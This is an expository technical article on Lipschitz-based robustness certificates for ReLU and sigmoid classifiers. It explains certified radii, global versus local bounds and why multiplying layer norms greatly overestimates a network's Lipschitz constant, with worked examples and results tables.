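# Lipschitz robustness certificates, and why they are hard to obtain for deep ReLU and sigmoid networks

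## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a proof that changing a particular input by less than a computed radius cannot alter a trained classifier's decision. In a Lipschitz certificate, the radius comes from a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. Interest in such proofs grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small to see could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. A certificate rules out every such change within its radius, which testing on more images cannot do because some inputs always remain untried. For ordinary deep networks, however, the provable radius tends to be much smaller than the true one, or takes too long to compute.

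### Scores, layers and activations

A classifier uses a function F to turn an input x, which is a list of n numbers, into one score for each of C classes. It then chooses the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, n is 784 (28 by 28 pixels, each between 0 for black and 1 for white) and C is 10.

In a feed-forward network, F alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, the activation. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write the ReLU version as

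z₁ = x,  zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ),

with a last layer that omits the activation and outputs the scores. Training sets the weight matrices Wᵢ and the offsets bᵢ. Without activations the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. Two activations matter here:

- ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Its slope is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t.
- The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which peaks at 1/4 when t = 0 and fades towards zero on both sides.

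Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, correcting earlier literature that had put it at 1. A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise, and the activation pattern at a given network input records which units are on. A ReLU network is linear wherever this pattern stays the same, but a sigmoid network has no such linear regions.

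### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples, and work on them continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces them with a picture of a panda that a network stops recognising after a change the eye cannot detect.

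Depth does not cause this weakness. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues also fooled a linear classifier and a sigmoid network on MNIST, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objected that people had read the results as a flaw of deep networks when linear classifiers have the same problem. In the 2013 experiments, random noise did far less damage than a deliberately chosen change, so a network can pass a noise test and still have an adversarial example very close by.

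The literature mostly uses two norms to measure how small a change is. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in ℓ2. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in both. The brightening is therefore the larger of the two changes in ℓ2 but the smaller in ℓ∞, so a radius is meaningless unless the norm is stated. To cover all ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 2.8.

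Neither norm models human sight well. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel leaves it legible but may flip pixels along its edges from black to white, which is a very large change in ℓ∞. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) list defining a better class of look-alike images as an open research direction.

### Margin, slope and distance

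The margin at an input is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, and it can be computed with one run of the network. We can judge robustness from the margin only if we also have a limit on how fast it can shrink as the input changes. This is because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decisions, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

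The Lipschitz constant supplies that limit. It is the smallest L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

in stated norms. For multiplication by a matrix, with Euclidean norms on both sides, L is the matrix's largest singular value, known as its spectral norm. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a region, usually a ball around one input. The definition applies to the scores. The decision itself jumps from one class to another at a boundary, so, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, no classifier that ever changes its answer can be Lipschitz in the strict sense.

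The true distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. A certified radius is a distance within which the decision provably cannot change, so it never exceeds the true distance. One such radius is the margin divided by a bound on how fast the scores can change.

Brau and colleagues show that the margin alone can be a very misleading measure of robustness. At one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network (a ResNet-56) has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Neither number is an exact distance, but the comparison is still valid because the ResNet's boundary is at most about 0.07 from the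 image and the 1-Lipschitz network's is at least about 0.24 away.

### Bounding the distance from both sides

An attack is a search for an input near x that gets a different decision. If it succeeds at distance d, the true distance is at most d. If it fails, nothing follows, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate works from the other direction: a proof of radius r shows that the true distance is at least r. Attack and certificate therefore trap the same quantity between them,

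certified radius ≤ true distance ≤ distance of the nearest adversarial example found,

and a wide gap may be the fault of either side.

On very small networks, an exact method can compute the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, which shows how far off the certificate and the attack each are. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared all three on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, averaging over 100 images and measuring the distance from each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. For the two-layer network, the certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.031, the exact distance 0.078 and the attack's distance 0.081. The certificate was therefore only 40% of the exact distance, while the attack overshot it by about 4%. With a third layer, the certificate fell to a third of the exact distance and the attack overshot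 it by 19%.

The exact method in that study could not handle MNIST networks of 100 units or more, so for those networks only the certified lower bound and the attack's upper bound were available. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared these two bounds on ten MNIST images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within the allowed ball. For networks trained normally or on attacked images, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's distance. The factor was below 1.5 for networks trained with certification in mind, so how much a certificate can prove depends on the network as well as on the method.

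### Robust, certifiable and correct

A classifier is robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input changes the decision. It is certifiable if a computation on the trained model can establish a radius within which the decision stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other.

A linear classifier can have an exact certificate and still not be robust. With two classes, the difference between the scores is w·x + b for some weight vector w, and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Suppose there are 784 weights, each 0.5 or −0.5, and the margin |w·x + b| is 0.7. Then ‖w‖₂ is 14, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.05. For the ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 392, so the distance is about 0.0018. That is less than half of one grey level in a 256-level image. Hundreds of imperceptible pixel changes,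 each in the direction that reduces the margin, can therefore add up to a wrong answer.

Conversely, a network can be hard to fool even when no proof is available. Tjeng and colleagues examined an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units after adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered by an attack. The best earlier method could certify 84.6% of the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, while an exact method proved that 90.3% were robust. The additional 5.7% of images had been robust all along, but the earlier, less computationally demanding method was too weak to prove it. Li and colleagues report more generally that exact methods can confirm high robustness in small networks with strong empirical defences, while most approximate methods cannot.

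A certificate also does not show that the decision is right. If a network labels a 7 as a 1, the certificate guarantees that it will also label nearby images as 1. A program that outputs "3" for every image has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, yet it is right only about one time in ten. Proving that a decision is correct would require knowing the true label at the time of use, which no existing method does.

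### Accuracy at a stated radius

To score a whole classifier, researchers fix a radius ε and count test images with known labels. True robust accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and on which no change of size up to ε alters the decision. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack of size ε. Every certified image is truly robust, and every truly robust image survives any attack, so

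certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the middle term exactly for MNIST classifiers in ℓ∞. The table gives their results for one convolutional design with 4,804 ReLU units, trained separately for each of four radii by a method that optimises a certificate.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary accuracy | After the PGD attack | Exact | Best earlier certificate |
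|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest radius, the three robustness figures agree to within two percentage points, so either the certificate or the attack is accurate enough. At radius 0.4, they differ by up to 23 points. The PGD attack is then almost as misleading as the certificate, because it fails to find existing adversarial examples for nearly one test image in ten. These failures were most likely when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the allowed ball.

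For a fixed network, a better attack can only lower the empirical figure, and a better proof can only raise the certified one. Tjeng and colleagues note that later attacks defeated several defences that had looked successful on publication. No later attack can refute a valid certified figure, though the figure may be far below the network's true robustness.

### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is a method that tries to prove robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, takes two standards for verifiers from logic, soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" never certifies anything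 false. Some methods relax soundness and guarantee only that a false certificate is improbable, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation. A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every input only "given enough time", and under a time limit it also leaves some inputs undecided. Lipschitz certificates are sound if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is valid, but they are normally incomplete. If an input's certified radius is less than ε, the input may be vulnerable, or the bound may be loose.

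The scoring rules of the field's annual contest reflect these priorities. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme that gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must support its claim, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on every unit, layer by layer, and systematically splits the problem into cases. For smaller networks it can also use an exact mixed-integer formulation like that of Tjeng and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

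## How does a bound on slope become a certified radius?

### The global certificate

Let k be the top class at an input x, and let j be any other class. The gap between their outputs is mⱼ(x) = Fₖ(x) − Fⱼ(x), and the margin M(x) is the smallest of these gaps. The prediction stays k as long as every gap stays positive, so a certificate has to bound how far each gap can fall when the input changes by δ.

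Suppose that the change moves Fₖ by a and Fⱼ by b. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, with Euclidean norms on both sides, the whole list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. The movements a and b are part of that total, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The gap itself changes by a − b, and

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

The left-hand inequality holds because 2(a² + b²) exceeds (a − b)² by (a + b)², which is never negative. The two sides are equal when b = −a, meaning that the top score falls by exactly as much as the rival score rises. No gap can therefore reach zero until the input has moved by at least

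r = M(x) / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). With a margin of 3 and L = 10, for example, the radius is 3/14.1, or about 0.21. Multiplying the last layer by ten doesn't change the radius, since the margin and L both grow tenfold. If the classifier ends with a softmax, the certificate can use the scores before it, because softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

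Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can serve as L. A value that is too low could produce a false certificate, but one that is too high only shrinks the radius. Because L is the same for every input, it needs computing only once, and each new certificate then takes one run of the network. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a separate local bound for each image.

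The same argument works in other norms, provided that L uses the same ℓp norm for inputs and scores. Only the factor √2 changes, becoming 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent of p (1/p + 1/q = 1). The factor is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, because in ℓ∞ both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) contains the general theorem.

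This factor is easy to get wrong. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives the ℓ∞ condition for robustness at radius ε as M > Lε/2, but it should be M > 2Lε. For example, a classifier with one input value x and the scores x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = 1 its margin is 2, and its decision changes at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. The correct condition gives a radius of exactly 1, but the printed one would certify any radius below 4.

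### What L alone can prove

If the only facts available are the margin M and the constant L, no method can guarantee a larger ℓ2 radius than M/(√2·L). To see why, pick any direction in input space and let t be the distance travelled from x along it. Consider a classifier with

Fₖ = M/2 − Lt/√2 and Fⱼ = −M/2 + Lt/√2,

and with every other score fixed far below these two. Its margin at x is M and its Lipschitz constant is exactly L, yet the two scores tie at t = M/(√2·L). A larger certificate based on M and L alone would be false for this classifier.

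Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the same idea with a double cone. If we plot a gap against position along a line through x, the curve must stay between two straight lines that cross at the gap's value at x, with slopes plus and minus its Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is the distance from x at which the lower line reaches zero. The gap of a trained network rarely falls that steeply all the way to the boundary, so the true distance is usually larger. Proving a larger radius requires more information about the network than the Lipschitz constant alone.

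### A constant for each pair of classes

One useful piece of extra information is how fast each gap can change. If Lₖⱼ is a Lipschitz constant for the difference Fₖ − Fⱼ, then that gap falls by at most Lₖⱼ‖δ‖, and the certified radius is

r = the smallest value of mⱼ(x) / Lₖⱼ over all classes j ≠ k.

The factor 2^(1/q) disappears because Lₖⱼ already applies to the difference between the two scores. Leino and colleagues proved this version as a refinement of a simpler one that adds the two scores' separate constants. The simpler version assumes that the top score falls and the rival rises as fast as each can, even if no single change to the input does both.

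The pairwise certificate helps most when scores rise and fall together. Suppose a classifier has one input, x, and scores 10x and 9x. At x = 1 the margin is 1, and the decision changes at x = 0, so the true distance is 1. The scores' separate Lipschitz constants add up to 19, which gives a radius of about 0.053. The constant of the pair of scores is √181, or about 13.5, and the global formula also gives about 0.053. The difference between the scores is x, which has constant 1, so the pairwise certificate gives the exact distance.

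In a deep network, part of this gain takes very little computation to obtain. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the difference between two scores is also a weighted sum, with weights wₖ − wⱼ. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore bound Lₖⱼ by ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖₂ times a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers together. This bound is at most √2 times the last layer's spectral norm times the same constant, and they used it in their experiments.

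With pairwise constants, a class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. For example, a runner-up that trails the predicted class by 1 with a pairwise constant of 2 allows a radius of 0.5, but a class that trails by 2 with a constant of 10 allows only 0.2.

### The local certificate

A classifier may be nearly flat around most images and steep only in narrow zones between classes. A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even far from the input x. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) avoids this by bounding the slope only inside a ball around x.

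Their theorem uses the gradient ∇mⱼ, the list of the gap's slopes with respect to each input value. Let Sⱼ(R) be the largest value of ‖∇mⱼ(y)‖ in the dual norm q over all points y within distance R of x. The decision then cannot change within

r = max over R > 0 of min{ mⱼ(x)/Sⱼ(R) for every j ≠ k, R }.

The proof follows the gap along the straight line from x to x + δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the gap is the integral of its slope along that line:

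mⱼ(x + δ) − mⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇mⱼ(x + tδ) · δ dt.

Hölder's inequality says that the inner product of a gradient and a perturbation δ is at most the gradient's dual norm times the perturbation's norm. For ℓ2 perturbations, both norms are Euclidean. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which is why a linear classifier's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances have different divisors. If ‖δ‖ ≤ R, the whole line from x to x + δ lies inside the ball, so the gap falls by at most Sⱼ(R)‖δ‖ and stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < mⱼ(x)/Sⱼ(R).

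The certified radius cannot exceed R, because Sⱼ(R) bounds slopes only inside the ball. Increasing R raises this cap, but the larger ball may include steeper slopes, which would reduce the radius that the bound can certify. The theorem holds for every R, so Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the best one by repeatedly halving an interval. They also note that limits on the input can tighten the bound. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum only has to cover the part of the ball that contains valid images.

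For linear classifiers, the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary because the gradient is the same everywhere. The theorem formally requires a gradient at every point, but a ReLU network has none where a unit switches on or off. Weng and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes at those points. They also gave a shorter proof that only requires each gap to be Lipschitz inside the ball.

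### Which classifiers Hein and Andriushchenko could bound

The theorem is only useful with a guaranteed upper bound on Sⱼ(R). Sampling gradients inside the ball can't provide one, because the samples may miss the steepest point. Hein and Andriushchenko derived explicit ℓ2 bounds for two kinds of classifier.

One was the kernel machine, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. With the Gaussian kernel, similarity decays exponentially with squared distance. The squared size of the gradient is then a sum over pairs of training examples, and they bounded each term separately. The resulting bound is valid but pessimistic, because the terms cannot all reach their worst values at the same point. They described it as "not very tight", and it took so much computation on MNIST's 60,000 training images that they evaluated it only for the best settings.

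The other was a network with one hidden layer, whose activation σ has a slope σ′ that increases steadily. Let uᵣ be the input weights of hidden unit r, and let vᵣ be the difference between the weights from that unit to the two scores. Then

‖∇mⱼ(y)‖₂² = Σ over all pairs r, s of βᵣₛ σ′(uᵣ·y) σ′(uₛ·y), where βᵣₛ = vᵣvₛ(uᵣ·uₛ).

Inside the ball, the input to unit r lies between uᵣ·x − R‖uᵣ‖₂ and uᵣ·x + R‖uᵣ‖₂. Because σ′ is increasing, it is smallest and largest at the ends of this range. Using the upper ends where βᵣₛ is positive and the lower ends where it is negative bounds the whole sum. Hein and Andriushchenko used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. Their formula does not cover the sigmoid, because the sigmoid's slope rises and then falls.

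In principle the method extends to more layers, but they found that almost every path through the network then needs separate treatment. Their network had 1,024 hidden units, so 1,024 paths lead from any one input value to any one score, and the sum has about a million terms. A second hidden layer of the same size would raise these counts to about a million paths and a trillion terms. The inputs to that layer would also no longer be linear functions of x, so their exact ranges would be harder to find. Later methods for deep networks instead bound the local slope layer by layer.

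With one hidden layer, the local certificate gave a larger radius than the global one. The global radius averaged between 21% and 69% of the local radius on MNIST, depending on how the network was trained, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to compare all these radii by hand. Let

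m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5,

and let the decision be the sign of m(x). The function equals −0.5 for x below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 0.5 from there on. It crosses zero at x = 0.5. At x = 3 its value is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the true distance to the boundary is 2.5. Since m is already the gap between the two possible decisions, the formulas need no factor of √2.

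The first layer's weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and 1, so its spectral norm is √2. The last layer's weights are 1 and −1, which also give a norm of √2. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. The product bound on the slope of m is therefore √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, and the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

The exact global Lipschitz constant of m is 1. The slope never exceeds 1 because the second unit cancels the first as soon as the second switches on. The certified radius is therefore 0.5/1 = 0.5.

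The local certificate uses the largest slope of m in the ball from 3 − R to 3 + R. For any R up to 2, m is flat throughout the ball, so the largest slope is 0 and only R limits the radius. Once R exceeds 2, the ball includes points below x = 1, where the slope is 1, and the minimum in the formula drops to 0.5. The best choice is R = 2, which gives a radius of 2.

| Method | Bound on the slope | Radius at x = 3 |
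|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2 | 0.25 |
| Exact global constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Local certificate | 0 (between x = 1 and x = 5) | 2 |
| True distance | | 2.5 |

The local certificate still falls 0.5 short of the true distance because its proof uses the largest slope in the ball instead of the average slope along the path. From x = 3 to the boundary, m is flat for a distance of 2 and then falls with slope 1 for a distance of 0.5. The average slope is 0.2, and dividing the total drop of 0.5 by 0.2 gives the true distance of 2.5. Computing such averages for every direction is much harder than bounding the maximum slope.

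The certified radius also depends on the choice of score function. The function g(x) = x − 0.5 has the same sign as m everywhere, so it makes the same decisions. Its slope is 1 and its value at x = 3 is 2.5, so even the global certificate gives the exact distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe a family of networks called signed distance classifiers. Like g, their score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

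### Is the global constant the problem?

Leino and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem that complicates Hein and Andriushchenko's conclusion. If a function's local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, then there is another function that makes the same decisions on those inputs and whose global constant certifies all of them at radius ε.

In the proof, any two of these inputs with different decisions must lie more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both decisions. Every point in space then gets the decision of the nearest certified input, and the new score is the signed distance to the resulting boundary, divided by ε. The slope of this score is at most 1/ε everywhere, and every input in the set is at least ε from the boundary. The theorem does not show that training can find such a function or that the function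 would classify new images well, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that such a function may be hard to obtain.

Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that, in an ordinary network, most of the loss comes from bounding the global constant badly. They estimated each step in the chain

margin / product-style bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ true distance.

For a normally trained MNIST network, the radius grew by a factor of 39.9 at the first inequality, 1.13 at the second and 1.82 at the third. The researchers also trained a network to have large certified radii, and its factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. These figures are rough because the researchers used the steepest gradients they could find, which may underestimate the true Lipschitz constants, and the distance found by an attack instead of the true distance.

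Hein and Andriushchenko also computed their global radius by multiplying layer norms. Their comparison therefore combined the effect of using a global constant with the effect of bounding it loosely, and the results of Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that the loose bound can shrink the radius much more. In the normally trained network, the median certified ℓ2 radius was 0.012, while the attack's median distance was 0.97. The specially trained network had a median certified radius of 1.02.

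### The cost of changing the norm

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, usually a much smaller one. For an input with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

An ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to r/√n. An ℓ∞ radius of r covers every ℓ2 change of up to r, but not every larger one, because the whole change may fall on a single value.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. Certificates on this dataset usually use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, where 1/255 is one step on the 256-level colour scale. Dividing that radius by √n gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, which is less than one step. The ℓ2 certificate covers a change of 36 steps to one colour value, or of one step to 1,296 values, but not of one step to all 3,072.

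Whether this conversion is exact depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the most damaging change alters every input value by the same magnitude, and dividing the ℓ2 distance by √n gives the exact ℓ∞ distance. If the decision depends on just one value, the two distances are equal, so the conversion understates the ℓ∞ distance by a factor of √n.

The choice of norm can also change which of two methods looks better. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 on MNIST, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036. On the same network design, an earlier method by Kolter and Wong that takes much more computation had certified more than 94% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but this guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1. An ℓ2 radius above 1 also rules out every attack that changes a single MNIST pixel, which an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 does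 not.

Measuring L directly in ℓ∞ avoids the conversion but brings other difficulties. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound in ℓ∞, and they restricted their experiments to ℓ2. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that applies even when every layer's ℓ∞ constant is at most 1. They considered networks that alternate matrix multiplications with activations applied to each unit separately, and studied how these networks learn simple logical functions of d inputs, each 0 or 1, such as whether all the inputs are 1.

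Any two different inputs of this kind are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞, and some 1-Lipschitz function certifies all of them at a radius of 1/2. The layer-by-layer networks, however large, cannot certify them all at a radius above 1/(2d). For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that limit is about 0.0006.

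## Why is multiplying layer norms so loose, and how much can be recovered?

### The product bound

The quickest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to treat each layer separately. If a function f stretches distances by at most a factor A, and g stretches them by at most B, then applying f and then g stretches them by at most AB. Luo and colleagues give the short proof. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K and an activation whose slope always lies between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, it follows that

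L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

This is the product bound. The offsets bᵢ do not appear in it because adding the same constant to two points does not change the distance between them. In a sigmoid network, each activation layer also multiplies the bound by 1/4, the sigmoid's maximum slope.

Computing the product bound requires only the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W. The standard method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. For a convolutional layer, the matrix is often too large to write out. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) avoids writing it out by using the automatic differentiation software that people already use for training. The paper's algorithm, AutoLip, gives the product bound for a network without branches. It also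 handles networks with branches, by multiplying Lipschitz constants along each path and adding the results where paths meet.

### What would make the bound exact

At any input x where a network has a well-defined slope, that slope is the matrix

J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁.

Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of one layer's activations. For ReLU, the slope is 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of J(x) over all inputs.

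A weight matrix usually stretches a single direction by its full spectral norm and every other direction by less. The product bound is therefore exact only if some small perturbation of the input points in the direction that W₁ stretches most, then reaches W₂ pointing in the direction that W₂ stretches most, and so on to the last layer. The activations cannot turn the perturbation without shortening it, because Dᵢ can only shrink entries or leave them unchanged. So, at the same input, the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers must already line up and every unit that carries part of the perturbation must be on.

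Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the product bound overestimates when each matrix stretches one direction far more than all the others and these directions are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so without an activation almost none of the change would pass from one to the other. With ReLU, more can pass if the units whose contributions have one sign switch off, because the remaining contributions no longer cancel. The best on/off pattern lets through a fraction 1/π, or about 0.32. The product bound is then too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five weight matrices. The overestimate from misalignment is usually smaller in trained networks, since their directions are not random and a matrix may stretch several directions almost equally.

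### How the excess grows with depth

Because the bound is a product, the errors multiply. If each activation layer doubles the overestimate, the bound is too large by a factor of 8 with four weight matrices and 512 with ten.

Scaman and Virmaux measured this growth on ReLU networks with 20 units per layer, trained on a function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a grid search comes very close to finding the steepest slope. They compared this slope with the product bound and with their own refinement, SeqLip. SeqLip divides the stretching of each inner matrix equally between the activation layers on either side, searches for the worst on/off pattern in each activation layer separately, and multiplies the results.

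| Weight matrices | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the true steepest slope rose less than threefold, while the product bound rose almost 600-fold. In every network, the bound exceeded the steepest slope by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer. SeqLip reduced the deepest network's bound by a factor of nearly 8, but the result was still 144 times the steepest slope.

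Convolutional networks trained on MNIST behaved similarly. With ten layers, the product bound was 4.5 million and SeqLip gave 820,000, while the steepest slope found by random search was 108. The search probably missed steeper slopes, so comparing the other two figures with 108 overstates their looseness by an unknown amount.

The best-known early figures are for AlexNet, which Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013. They listed norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these norms is about 790,000. Scaman and Virmaux used different trained weights and obtained 36.2 million, which SeqLip reduced to 5.45 million. With a constant of 36.2 million, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.0000002, far less than one brightness step in one colour value.

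The SeqLip figure for AlexNet is also an approximation, not a guaranteed bound. Trying every on/off pattern is feasible only for layers of about 20 units, so for larger layers Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search that can miss the worst pattern. For AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. They did not determine how far AlexNet's true constant lies below these numbers.

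### Four causes of the slack

In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the looseness to four causes. They first prove that the product bound is exact for a typical square weight matrix followed by a single activation layer. The bound becomes loose once an activation sits between two matrices, an arrangement networks need to represent general functions.

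Some units never respond to the input. Kuang and colleagues illustrate these "dead" units with a two-step network:

y = ReLU(1000x),  z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 10⁶, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative, so the input to the last ReLU is never positive and z is always 0. They also construct a unit that has a slope of a million while an earlier unit's value lies in a certain interval, and is flat otherwise. That slope matters only if some input to the network puts the earlier unit's value in that interval, and the layer norms contain no information about this.

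The offsets, or biases, determine whether the slopes of different units add up or cancel. Suppose 100 ReLU units all receive the same number x and have output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Each of the two weight matrices has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If every offset is 1, the units cancel in pairs and the output is constant. If the offsets alternate between 1 and −1, the output has slope −50 between x = −1 and x = 1. Both networks have the same weights, so a method that ignores the offsets must give a bound of at least 50 for both. Kuang and colleagues build similar examples with tanh and sine activations, and note that the bound can become looser in this way at every layer of a deep network.

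Rescaling can inflate the bound without changing the network's output. Since ReLU(at) = a·ReLU(t) for any positive a, dividing a unit's incoming weights and offset by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and the matrices before and after it are both the identity, so the product bound is 1. If we rescale only the first unit this way, the first matrix still has norm 1 because of the second unit, but the second matrix now has norm 100, so the bound rises to 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

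This slack is recoverable, since one can search for the scaling that gives the smallest product. The search even works for activations such as the sigmoid, where rescaling a unit would change the function. The slope matrix J(x) stays the same if we insert a positive diagonal matrix Λᵢ and its inverse around each Dᵢ, because diagonal matrices can swap places. For activations whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, this gives the bound

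L ≤ ‖W_KΛ_{K−1}‖₂ × … × ‖Λ₂⁻¹W₂Λ₁‖₂ × ‖Λ₁⁻¹W₁‖₂

for every choice of the Λᵢ.

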